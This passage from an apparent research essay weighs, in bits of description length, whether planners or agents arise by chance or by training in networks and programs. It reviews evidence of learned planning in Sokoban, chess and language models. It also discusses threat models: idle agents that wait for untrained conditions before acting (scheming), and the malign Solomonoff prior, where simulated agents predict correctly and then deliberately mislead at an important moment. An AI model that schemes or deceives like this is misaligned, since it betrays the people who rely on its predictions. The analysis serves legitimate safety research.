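| 2 | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 (3.1%) | 4 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 (2.1%) | 26 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 (1.6%) | 58 |

When the maximum number of states rises from three to five, the number of programs grows two-thousandfold, while the share of good programs falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. Good programs remain easy to find by chance, at odds of about 1 in 60, or six bits. Good programs that track a belief become rare much faster, falling from 3.1% of all programs to 0.02%, or about 12 bits. The other 98.6% of the good programs with up to five states do well in some way that a designer starting from Bayes' rule would not have written down.

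This is the best evidence here that chance favours working heuristics over anything like a model of the world. But it depends on counting every program equally, which a simplicity prior doesn't do. If a prior gave a quarter of its weight to the programs in the first row of the table and a quarter to the new programs in each later row, the share of good belief-tracking programs would be nearly 6% instead of 0.02%. Most of that share comes from win-stay, lose-go, which counts as belief-tracking only as the crudest possible approximation, a "belief" with two levels. With a simplicity prior, the answer depends heavily on whether the smallest members of a category belong in it, a problem that also arose with thermostats.

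Larger agents also have little to gain in this task. The best two-state program earned 88% of the ideal strategy's reward, and the best five-state program earned 96%.

### Random learning algorithms

Controllers like these react to what they observe. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how often chance produces a program that can also learn. Their programs are made of simple mathematical instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers", in three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one adjusts the memory after receiving the right answer.

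For the simplest task, the program had to learn to predict a weighted sum of eight numbers. To raise the odds of success, the experiment allowed only the operations used in a known solution and fixed the program's length at the ten instructions needed. A program counted as acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written standard method. About 1 random program in 10 million was acceptable, which is 23 bits of luck.

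Adding a constant to the weighted sum lengthens the known solution from 10 instructions to 14. About 1 in a trillion programs was acceptable, a rarity of 40 bits. The four extra instructions, with slightly more memory and more operations to choose from, made success about 100,000 times less likely, or roughly four bits per added instruction. When the data came from a small nonlinear network, random search found no solution.

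A typical learning program adjusts its weights step by step to reduce an error, which puts it somewhere near Newton's method on Demski's continuum of search. It isn't an agent in the usual sense, because it predicts numbers and doesn't act. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how often internal search arises by chance. Even in a language tailored to the problem, learning programs are far rarer than programs that balance a pole.

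Real and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which copies the best programs so far and changes them slightly. It was about five times as efficient as random search on the simplest task and about 23,000 times as efficient on the hardest linear task. On the nonlinear data, it found programs that use backpropagation to work out how to adjust both layers of a network. So a program that is rare among random programs isn't necessarily hard to find by other means.

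### Networks that work with almost any weight

One older result seems to show that random networks can do much more than this. Gaier and Ha (2019) built networks that drive a simulated car, walk on two legs and swing up a pole without any training of the weights (*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*). No network without a hidden layer can solve the swing-up task. With a random weight, their network averaged 515 points on it and an ordinary network averaged 7. Training the weights brought both above 900.

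But these networks came from an evolutionary search, not from chance. The search chose which neurons to connect and what function each neuron computes. In the eighth generation, the swing-up network still failed with nearly all weights. By the 32nd, it could swing the pole and keep the cart near the centre, and by the 128th it could also balance the pole.

All the connections also share a single "random weight". When each connection got its own random weight instead, the average score fell from 515 to 57. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the weights matters little, but their consistency matters, especially consistency of sign. The final swing-up network had 52 connections. If even 20 of their signs had to be right and each were drawn independently, only about one random draw in a million would get them all right.

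They had first tried, without success, to evolve networks that tolerate a different random weight on every connection. At one point the networks did balance poles and make walkers walk, but only because a bug had set all the weights to the same random value.

In the toy model's terms, these networks need little luck in their weights because selection has already put nearly all the information in the wiring. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) instead leaves the weights random and optimizes the individual neurons, and its results suggest that this may be easier than evolving the wiring from scratch. Both results depend on a search, over either wiring or neurons, so neither is evidence about what a wholly random network contains.

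The same caution applies to a recent result about large models. *Neural Thickets* (2026) started with trained language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. It made 1,000 copies of each, changed each copy's weights at random, and tested the copies on reasoning tasks. Many copies did better than the original on some task, though often worse on others, and improvements were more common with larger models. Guessing weight changes at random worked well enough to serve as a method of further training.

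Useful specialists are common by chance near a model that training has already made competent. A random change to such a model slightly alters billions of well-chosen parameters, while a draw from the prior starts with no trained parameters. The result therefore matters for what training can reach, but it doesn't raise the estimate of how often small agents turn up in random networks.

### Planners

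To compare the measured shares, we can convert each one to the number of coin tosses that someone would have the same chance of guessing correctly in a row.

| What the random system does | Share that succeed | Bits of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Balances a pole (Oller and colleagues) | Over 3% | About 5 |
| Forages well (Ma and Hermundstad) | 1.6% | 6 |
| Forages well and tracks a belief (Ma and Hermundstad) | 0.02% | 12 |
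| Learns a weighted sum (Real and colleagues) | 1 in 10 million | 23 |
| Learns a weighted sum plus a constant (Real and colleagues) | 1 in a trillion | 40 |

The rows come from different languages and tasks, so the exact gaps between them don't mean much. But simple controllers clearly arise often by chance if they get suitable inputs. A large random system should contain many that pass the loosest test for agency, although connecting one to the right inputs and outputs can easily add more complexity than the controller itself.

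None of these studies measures how often planners arise. The foraging programs have at most five states, too few to store a map and compare routes through it, and the learning programs predict numbers. The claim that capable planners rarely arise by chance is therefore an inference from how quickly the share of programs that succeed falls as the task gets more demanding. The inference seems good, but it depends on how short a planner can be and how many different planners would work.

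As a rough illustration, suppose a simple planner needs 50 instructions and each takes four bits to specify, as in the learning programs, for a total of 200 bits. Chance should supply only about 44 bits in a trillion-parameter model with random contents, which leaves the planner 156 bits short, without counting any connections. For even one to be likely, there would have to be about 10^47 different planners of that length that work equally well. There could be that many, because a program can do the same thing in a great many ways, though the four-bit figure already includes some of this variety. But someone who thinks planners are common in random networks needs a reason to believe that there are that many, or that a much shorter planner exists.

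Random search is unlikely to show how often planners arise by chance. Real and colleagues could test up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, and their largest searches used 10,000 cores for five days. At full speed that is about 4 × 10^13 programs, enough to find something that occurs about once in 2^45 programs. A random search of that size would almost certainly find no planners, whether they occur once in 2^60 programs or once in 2^600.

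## When a system with an agent inside has the shorter description

Almost no random system does a useful task, and engineers keep only the ones that do. Including an agent makes a useful system's description longer, which counts against the system under a simplicity prior. But an agent that does part of the task can replace other code, and the whole system may then have a shorter description than one without an agent.

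### Idle agents and working agents

Start with a program that does the task and contains no agent. Adding an agent of a bits, with w more bits to connect it to inputs and outputs, makes the program a + w bits longer. If the agent contributes nothing to the score, it is an idle agent, and it multiplies the program's weight by

2^-(a + w)

A working agent does part of the task, so r bits of other code can go. It multiplies the program's weight by

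2^(r − a − w)

Suppose the original program takes 1,000 bits, the agent takes 120 and the connections between them take 60. If the agent works, it replaces 300 bits of the program's rules.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 1 |
| Idle agent added | 1,180 | 2^-180, or about 6 × 10^-55 |
| Working agent added | 880 | 2^120, or about 10^36 |

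The agent's 180 bits make the program extremely improbable if the agent is idle, but a working agent can make it much more probable than the original. The break-even point is r = 180. At r = 170, the program with the working agent would be 1,024 times less probable than the original, and at r = 190 it would be 1,024 times more probable, so the two programs are similarly probable only when r is within a few bits of 180.

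An idle agent can be fully connected. It might read the inputs and leave the outputs alone until something happens that never happened in training, which is roughly what people fear from a scheming system. Describing such an agent takes all of w, and perhaps a few more bits to keep it from interfering before then. Leaving out the connections shortens the description, but then the agent can't affect anything.

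For a complete agent, the comparison depends on the length of the whole program. If that is less than 880 bits, the program beats the one with the small working agent. The size of the embedded agent matters only through this total. If two agents need the same connections, a 200-bit agent that replaces 500 bits beats a 50-bit agent that replaces 100.

The weights of separate programs add, so many longer agent-free programs could together outweigh a shorter one that contains an agent. A task may have a huge number of agent-free solutions, much as most of the good foraging programs tracked no belief. But it would take 2^120 agent-free programs of the original length to match the weight of one program that a working agent has shortened by 120 bits.

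### All the idle agents together

All the versions of an agent-free program with an idle agent added weigh no more, together, than the program does alone, even though there are infinitely many of them. Suppose someone writes the agent-free program and then chooses each bit of an addition by tossing a coin, stopping when the addition is complete. An addition of n bits has a chance of 2^-n, which is also the factor by which it reduces the program's weight. Only one addition can come up, so the chances sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, which relies on the condition mentioned earlier, that no valid program is the beginning of another.

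They would reach that limit only if every possible addition were an agent. The actual sum is the chance that the coin tosses write a connected agent. If 2^20 different agents would do, each taking 180 bits with its connections, that chance is 2^-160, or about 7 × 10^-49. (Longer agents add something, depending on what share of longer strings are agents.)

An idle agent makes a program longer, but it doesn't change the number of parameters in a network, and the parameters that the task doesn't need must still have some value. Suppose the task fixes some of a network's parameters and leaves a billion random bits free. Every setting of the free bits does the task equally well and has the same weight. The probability of an idle agent, given good performance, is then the probability of finding one in a billion random bits, so the earlier count for random bits applies. The chance that a particular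 120-bit agent appears is less than 1 in 10^27, even if it needs no connections to the rest of the network.

Selection for performance only reduces the space available to idle agents in a network, but working agents keep their advantage. A network that needs 180 particular bits leaves 120 more bits free than one that needs 300, so 2^120 times as many parameter settings produce it.

### Optimizers as compressed policies

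All this arithmetic assumes that an agent can replace more code than it adds. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect that it sometimes can, which is that a search procedure compresses the behaviour it produces. A program that searches for good actions doesn't have to store them. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. Doing the task well requires complex behaviour.
2. Training favours systems with short descriptions.
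3. A program that searches for good actions is shorter than one that stores them.
4. No program without search is shorter still.
5. Training can reach the program that searches.

Whether good performance needs complex behaviour depends on the task. A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly with simple rules, so search would not make it shorter. Hubinger and colleagues mention a classifier trained on random noise, which has to produce complex outputs, but those outputs have no pattern that a shorter program could exploit. Search should shorten the program most for tasks like chess or Go, which have a vast number of positions but one general strategy (look ahead, guided by rules of thumb) that works in nearly all of them.

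Their example of the saving is a single long maze. The 200-bit planner assumed earlier and 60 bits of connections would take 260 bits in total. At two bits a move, a list of turns would be longer than that for any route of more than 130 moves. The planner would also solve other mazes, although training involved only one.

But a list of turns is a weak alternative to the planner. The wall-follower's rule is much shorter than the list, probably shorter than the planner, and good enough for many mazes. So r in the formula should be the length of the code in the best solution without an agent, and in many tasks a good rule of thumb makes r small. This seems to me the weakest point of the argument, and Hubinger and colleagues' maze example leaves it out.

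The premise that training favours short descriptions is also less certain for networks than for programs. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly every training method to have some simplicity bias, whether from explicit penalties on the parameters, the network's design or its limited capacity. But they contrast deep learning with evolution, which selects DNA. DNA is far too short to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode a compact procedure for building them. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it doesn't need such a procedure. Search also takes computing time, which description length doesn't measure.

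There is now some theory on whether training can find a program that searches. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer (the standard design for language models) that searches a graph, and proves that gradient-based training can find it. With k layers, the transformer searches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The proof assumes suitably curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't establish that training on ordinary data would find the same program.

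Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument for search, based on variety instead of length. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits and the task has N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Building a system that does x bits of its own search in every situation uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training has to divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

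x + (P − f(x)) / N

Suppose training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization to divide equally among N kinds of situation, and that building a search process takes f(x) = 1,000 bits and adds x = 20 bits in each kind. With 10 kinds, a system without search gets 1,000 bits for each and a system with search gets 920. With 100 kinds, the figures are 100 and 110. The two systems are equal when N = f(x)/x, which is 50 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and real situations usually have a lot in common, which lowers the effective N.

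### What has to be short

An agent's description has to include its machinery as well as its goal, as it did for AlphaGo. People sometimes leave the machinery out when they shorten the compression argument to "training selects for search with a simple objective". The goal "get to red things" may take only 10 bits, but a system that pursues it also needs to recognize red things, predict the results of its moves and compare routes. If these take another 500 bits and a set of reflexes does the same job in 400, the reflexes are 2^110 times as probable under the simplicity prior.

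The length of the goal does matter between systems that are otherwise the same. If two planners differ only in their goals, and those goals take 10 and 15 bits, the planner with the shorter goal is 32 times as probable. The worry that wrong goals are simpler than right ones applies to this comparison, but not to whether a system contains a planner.

An agent adds much less to the length of a system's description if the system already has the machinery the agent needs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this could happen in systems that model people, which may need a general way to work out what someone with a given goal would do. The same machinery, given a different goal, could choose the system's own actions.

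In the earlier example, describing the agent took 120 bits. If a planner is already present as one of about 1,000 components, referring to it takes about 10 bits, and a goal might take 20 more, for a total of 30. With 60 bits of connections, the descriptions with and without the agent are then equally long at r = 90 instead of 180. Such an agent still reduces the weight by a factor of 2^90, or about 10^27, if it is idle, so reusing a planner doesn't make idle agents likely.

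Shared machinery also shortens the descriptions of alternatives to the agent. If a system contains a good model of a person and its task is to imitate that person, the shortest instruction may be to output whatever the model predicts, which requires no new goal. Whether shared machinery favours agents therefore depends on the task.

The word "small" is also ambiguous here. The agent in this example adds only 30 bits, but it uses parts of the larger system to perceive, predict and plan. If we count those parts, it may be nearly as large as a complete agent.

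### Several agents in one system

Selection could also produce several agent-like parts in one system. An animal that meets a predator may need to fight or flee, and may not know which until it has seen how fast the predator is. If waiting to plan is too dangerous, it helps to work out both plans in parallel and choose between them at the last moment. Separate modules might also develop because the goals in an environment vary independently, so that finding food and hiding from predators need different circuits. And a system that predicts groups of people may do so more efficiently by simulating several of them, with their different goals, and letting them interact.

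These are conjectures, but the same formula applies to them. Suppose one circuit that handles four goals takes 300 bits to describe, while four specialized circuits take 50 bits each and a switch between them takes 20. The specialized version takes 220 bits in total, so it is 2^80 times as probable as the single circuit. But a single 120-bit planner that accepts any of the four goals, at 10 bits each, would take 180 bits with the same switch. A prior that rewards short descriptions favours one shared planner over several separate agents whenever the goals can use the same methods. The result can differ in a network that passes its input through each layer only once, because the network may have to store a separate copy of the planner everywhere the planner is used.

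If agents arise by chance, larger networks should contain more of them whatever the task, mostly in unused regions and with goals unrelated to training. If training selects them because they are useful, they should appear when they help with the task, take similar forms in separately trained networks and affect what the network does.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and others at DeepMind designed a network that learned to play it very well by trial and error. They gave it no search procedure and no explicit model of the game, but it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

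Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design and looked for plans inside it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it, far better than similar probes given only the board. These predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when they ran into a wall.

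A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed along either. Then they changed the network's internal activity to represent the long route. When they did this at the last layer, the network solved 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels by the long route. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

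Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. In 59 of them, activity on a square represents a future move there or helps combine such moves. Learned weights extend each path one square at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and removes it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

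The planning part takes up 59 of the network's 96 channels, so it isn't small compared with the network. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The planning part's description may still be fairly short, because the network applies the same weights to every square. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. A compact rule that produces long plans would fit the compression argument's prediction, although Taufeeque and colleagues didn't measure the rule's length in bits.

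Taufeeque and colleagues say the network settles the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They also found that its objective differs from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step. The plan's internal values don't represent length at all. The network takes whichever route connects first, usually the shorter one, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

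They call this difference benign, and it falls far short of an agent with its own goal. The planner still tries to get boxes onto targets, which is what training rewarded, and it chooses the whole network's moves. The network is better described as a complete agent with a planner at its centre than as a system with a separate agent inside, though the planner could count as a working agent under the internal-search test.

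Usefulness explains this planner much better than chance does. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues checked copies of their network saved during the first 50 million moves of training and found that the plans became readable at about the time that extra thinking began to help. If the planner had arisen by chance, we would not expect it to appear at that point in training or to take the same form in five networks.

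Sokoban is a favourable case for planning because few shortcuts work and the network's grid-shaped memory and repeated computation suit the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary image-processing design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their methods would be unlikely to find an idle agent, because they probed for plans to solve the puzzle and intervened to test whether those plans changed the network's moves.

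### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, the evidence goes back to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, and ran it without the program's usual search. On difficult puzzles, a probe could read the player's move after next from the network's activity. Disturbing the activity on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. The paper showed look-ahead but not search, because it followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives.

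Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network processes several lines of play. The depth and method of look-ahead depend heavily on the position.

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output didn't. Look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers increasingly shifted the choice toward safe play, and most of the winning moves were sacrifices. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

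So a chess network can contain a part that looks ahead and finds the winning move, and still play a different one. This is about as close as these studies come to an embedded part that conflicts with the system around it, but there is no sign that the part has any goal besides winning at chess. Finding a planner inside a network also isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### Planning in language models

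Language models plan too, though the examples so far are modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word later and to prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" has to write "an" first.

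One study tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The study found features inside the models that represented the planned word. Switching these off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them corrected many failures, even in the middle-sized models. With rhyming couplets, the larger models often picked a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

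Planning of this kind seems to depend on the model as well as the task. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a planning circuit in small open models, replicating an earlier finding in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that a probe can read plenty of information about future words from models that don't use it to choose their output. Models use this information only at particular scales and in particular designs.

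These planning features are small parts of very large networks, but they are hardly small agents. In Hanna and Ameisen's analysis, only a modest share of the total influence on the next word passed through them. A feature for "accountant" represents a word the model is about to write, and it makes the model more likely to write "an" first. This keeps the sentence grammatical, which training on text rewards. The feature has no objective beyond that sentence, and these results give no evidence that it arose by chance.

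## Simple programs that generate whole worlds with agents in them

In the cases so far, an agent's own code has always added to the description of the system that contains it. A program can avoid this extra length by containing only simple rules and a starting point. The rules run for a very long time and agents develop, much as physics and chemistry led to animals on Earth. A simplicity prior most plausibly favours embedded agents in this case, because a program's weight depends on its length and not on its running time.

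The agents in such a program can be large, even though the program's description is short. A civilization that fills a galaxy is still a part of the program that simulates it.

### How Solomonoff induction makes a prediction

The main argument about such agents concerns Solomonoff induction, the method that keeps every program consistent with the data so far. For a string x of observed bits, M(x) is the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 0 is then, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets it out,

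P(next bit is 0) = M(x followed by 0) / M(x)

Suppose x is 0101 and only three programs print it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only zeros, and another 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only ones. Their weights are in the ratio 16:1:1. The first two predict that the next bit is 0 and have 17/18 of the weight, so the probability of a 0 is about 94%. If a 0 comes next, it rules out the program that prints ones.

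If a computable process generates the data, the method's predictions become accurate after enough observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states this standard result formally. It holds because the data never rule out the program that generates them. If that program is K bits long, M(x) never falls below 2^-K, so the method's errors add up to at most K bits, however long the sequence. This bound still allows some bad mistakes. With K = 1,000, the method could assign the correct outcome a probability of one in a million on fifty separate occasions, since each of these errors adds about 20 bits to the total.

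### A world in sixteen bytes

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns move across the grid, and some large patterns can work as computers.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) uses Conway's Game of Life to estimate how short a program could be and still produce agents with preferences. Programmers have written the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in an 8 × 8 square, which takes 8 bytes, and that an instruction such as "read this cell every so many steps" takes 2. With the 6-byte program, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

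The number of bits needed to specify the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. As evidence, Xu cites a 10-cell pattern that grows for ever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither is close to being intelligent. A program could instead fill an enormous grid with the output of a short random-number routine. If the rules can produce intelligent life at all, a large enough grid would probably contain some eventually, and the starting state would take few bits to specify.

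### How the inhabitants could influence a prediction

Christiano published the argument in 2016, and Xu's post is an expanded version of it. It goes as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent agents develop.
2. Some of these agents discover that their world has simple rules. They infer that a program that simulates their world and outputs some part of it has a lot of weight in the prior.
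3. They would like to influence other worlds, and they realize that somebody there may use Solomonoff induction to make an important decision.
4. They simulate such worlds to find out what data the predictor will see, and write the same data somewhere that a short program would read.
5. Programs that read this place predict correctly, so they survive while others drop out.
6. At the important moment, the agents write something else.

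Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to cheat. The agents in the world it generates decide to cheat, which adds nothing to the program's length.

A thought experiment in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) seems to point the other way. In it, adding a giant pink rabbit to a simple simulated world replaces that world with a much more complicated one. This is true of the simulated world on its own, but if the person who adds the rabbit also lives in a simple world, the rabbit follows from the rules of that larger world. A program then needs only those rules and the simulation's location in the larger world.

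Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why an indirect description could be the shortest one. Its programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks, but they can run quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to write it in Python and quote it. In the same way, the shortest description of some data from our world might be a simpler world whose inhabitants simulate ours.

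### The cost of the address

A program that simulates our universe doesn't yet predict what one camera on Earth will record. It also has to find the camera. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes an accounting by Wei Dai that splits each program into three terms:

direct program = laws + our starting state + pointer to the camera

program with agents = laws + the agents' starting state + pointer to their copy

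Wei Dai assumes that both worlds have the same laws, so the first term cancels. If the two starting states are about equally complicated, the comparison depends only on the pointers.

Pointers can be long. Specifying one cubic centimetre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes about 350 bits, nearly three times the length of Xu's whole program. The agents can make their copy easier to find, for example by writing it in a cell that was alive at the start. But they have many possible cameras to imitate. If they imitate a different one in each of N places, a program still needs an address, including log2 N bits to specify which of those places to read.

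The agents save bits by ignoring most targets. For example, they have no reason to imitate data from an empty cubic centimetre between galaxies, because nobody bases a decision on it. Xu suggests that they can save more by concentrating on predictors whose version of the prior happens to make the agents' world simple, and on important decisions. He thinks the first gains them a factor of a million to a billion and the second another factor of a thousand, which together save 30 to 40 bits.

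We can leave those two savings aside, along with the program length needed to single out our world from other possible worlds, since both programs have to do that. Suppose that people in our universe make important predictions on 10^20 occasions, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Bits needed for | Direct program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' world and output channel | 0 | 128 |
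| The place and time in our world | 350 | 66 |
| Total | 350 | 194 |

The program with agents is 156 bits shorter, which makes it about 10^47 times as probable. But the direct program can also ignore empty space if it includes a definition of "a place where somebody makes an important prediction". If that definition takes d bits, the direct program's total falls to d + 66 bits, making it the shorter program when d is less than 128. The comparison therefore depends on whether defining important predictors takes fewer bits than specifying a world whose inhabitants will identify them without being given a definition.

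Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion. He can't tell whether the laws of the agents' world or the pointer to our planet is longer, but he gives a reason why the pointer can't be much longer than the laws. The agents' world is full of intelligent life, so a program that contains its laws needs few extra bits to describe intelligence, and that description makes our planet easy to find. In the example, the direct program could use the agents' world as part of its definition, so d can't be far above 128 and the agents' advantage would be small at best.

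Xu also argues that 16 bytes, or even 1,000, is very little compared with the data behind an important decision, which would contain at least a million bytes of information. But only differences in length matter under a simplicity prior, so an extra 16 bytes (128 bits) count as heavily in a program of a million bytes as in one of a hundred.

### What the agents would have to know

Michael Cohen, in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2021), objects that the agents can't know which part of their world the program outputs. He considers a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that works with symbols on tapes. Its instructions for writing output are separate from the ones that run the world, so the agents can't learn about them by studying their world. For a small machine with ten states, he counts 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, or about 10^38. Even if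 the agents built a conspicuous beacon, the program would be no more likely to output it than any other part of their world.

Christiano replied that the camera has the same problem. In terms of fundamental physics, camera data on a hard drive is an arbitrary arrangement of matter, and hardly any output rule would pick it out. The agents can write their data in places that more rules would find, such as the most energetic events in their universe, and they can use many places at once, so they don't have to know the right rule. He also thinks the attempt would take few of their resources. If the agents make it with a probability of only 1%, the penalty is about 7 bits.

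He concedes that the agents have one disadvantage, because they act much later than a camera on the early Earth, in a world with more going on. According to Wyeth, Demski made the related point that specifying a very late time may take too many bits. A round number like 10^100 has a short description, but an arbitrary hundred-digit number takes about 332 bits, so the agents would have to write their data at times with short descriptions.

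Christiano's reply seems right, because the agents are competing with a camera that nobody designed to be easy to find. But it doesn't show that the agents would try, and he acknowledges that they would never learn whether they had succeeded.

The agents also need to know whom they are influencing. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), points out that no program can compute the universal prior exactly, so agents inside programs can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A reply under the post argues that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the agents may only need a more efficient one. Anyone who used such a prior in practice would also have to approximate it, and the argument then depends on how well the agents could predict that approximation.

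Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the agents' world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other worlds. Programs that predicted interference at an important moment also lose weight each time such a moment passes without it.

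The danger may also extend beyond Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argues in a review under Xu's post that any powerful reasoner with a preference for simple explanations might conclude that it is in a simulation and try to please the simulators. It could reason about them without simulating them. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that Solomonoff induction isn't essential. If they are right, an AI could be misled by its beliefs about agents elsewhere without containing any of those agents.

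A limit on running time would remove most programs that simulate whole worlds. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed instead a prior based on the fastest way to compute the data. A commenter under Wyeth's post prefers a simple cap on length and running time. Another replies that a cap would usually exclude our own universe too, leaving only efficient approximations as predictors, and that some of those might have goals of their own. Such a predictor could be accurate on average but make a few deliberate errors when they mattered, and still stay within the guaranteed limit on total error.

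### Self-replicating programs in a random mixture

The first step of the argument is that simple rules can produce organized things that nobody described. This can be tested on a small scale, though nobody can run a simulated world long enough to see whether a civilization appears. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in the language they used, including some that copy a byte from one place to another.

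In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it again. A program could therefore overwrite its partner or itself. The programs had no task or score, and random mutation changed bytes at a low rate. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected these takeovers by measuring how well the memory compressed, since memory full of copies compresses much better than random memory.

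Few of these takeovers came from replicators that were present at the start. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers had planted a working replicator. Takeovers were about as common without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, later revised this conclusion in *BFF*. They built a detector that tests each program individually by running it with random partners for five generations and checking how much of it survives. This let them separate the first appearance of a replicator from its spread.

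| Method | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the distance between the reading and writing positions to exactly one program length. Interaction found replicators about six times as efficiently as uniform random sampling, but random sampling with better-chosen bytes was more efficient still. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how copied pieces could combine, replicators still appeared but didn't take over. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

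One program in 29 million is a replicator, which is as likely as getting about 25 bits right by chance. A program has 512 bits, so most of its bytes can vary. The simplest learning programs in the earlier experiments were about as rare, but a replicator needs to arise by chance only once, because it then makes thousands of copies of itself. Counting the patterns in a random string can therefore greatly underestimate how many there will be after the string has run as a program.

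The whole mixture also has a short description. A pseudo-random number generator supplied its starting bytes, so the simulation's code and a short seed are enough to reproduce a run, including every replicator in it.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In one variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant that needed only 25 bytes, but no replicator appeared in either version after billions of executions. Simple rules that can support replicators therefore don't always produce them in a practical amount of time.

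### Whether the replicators are agents

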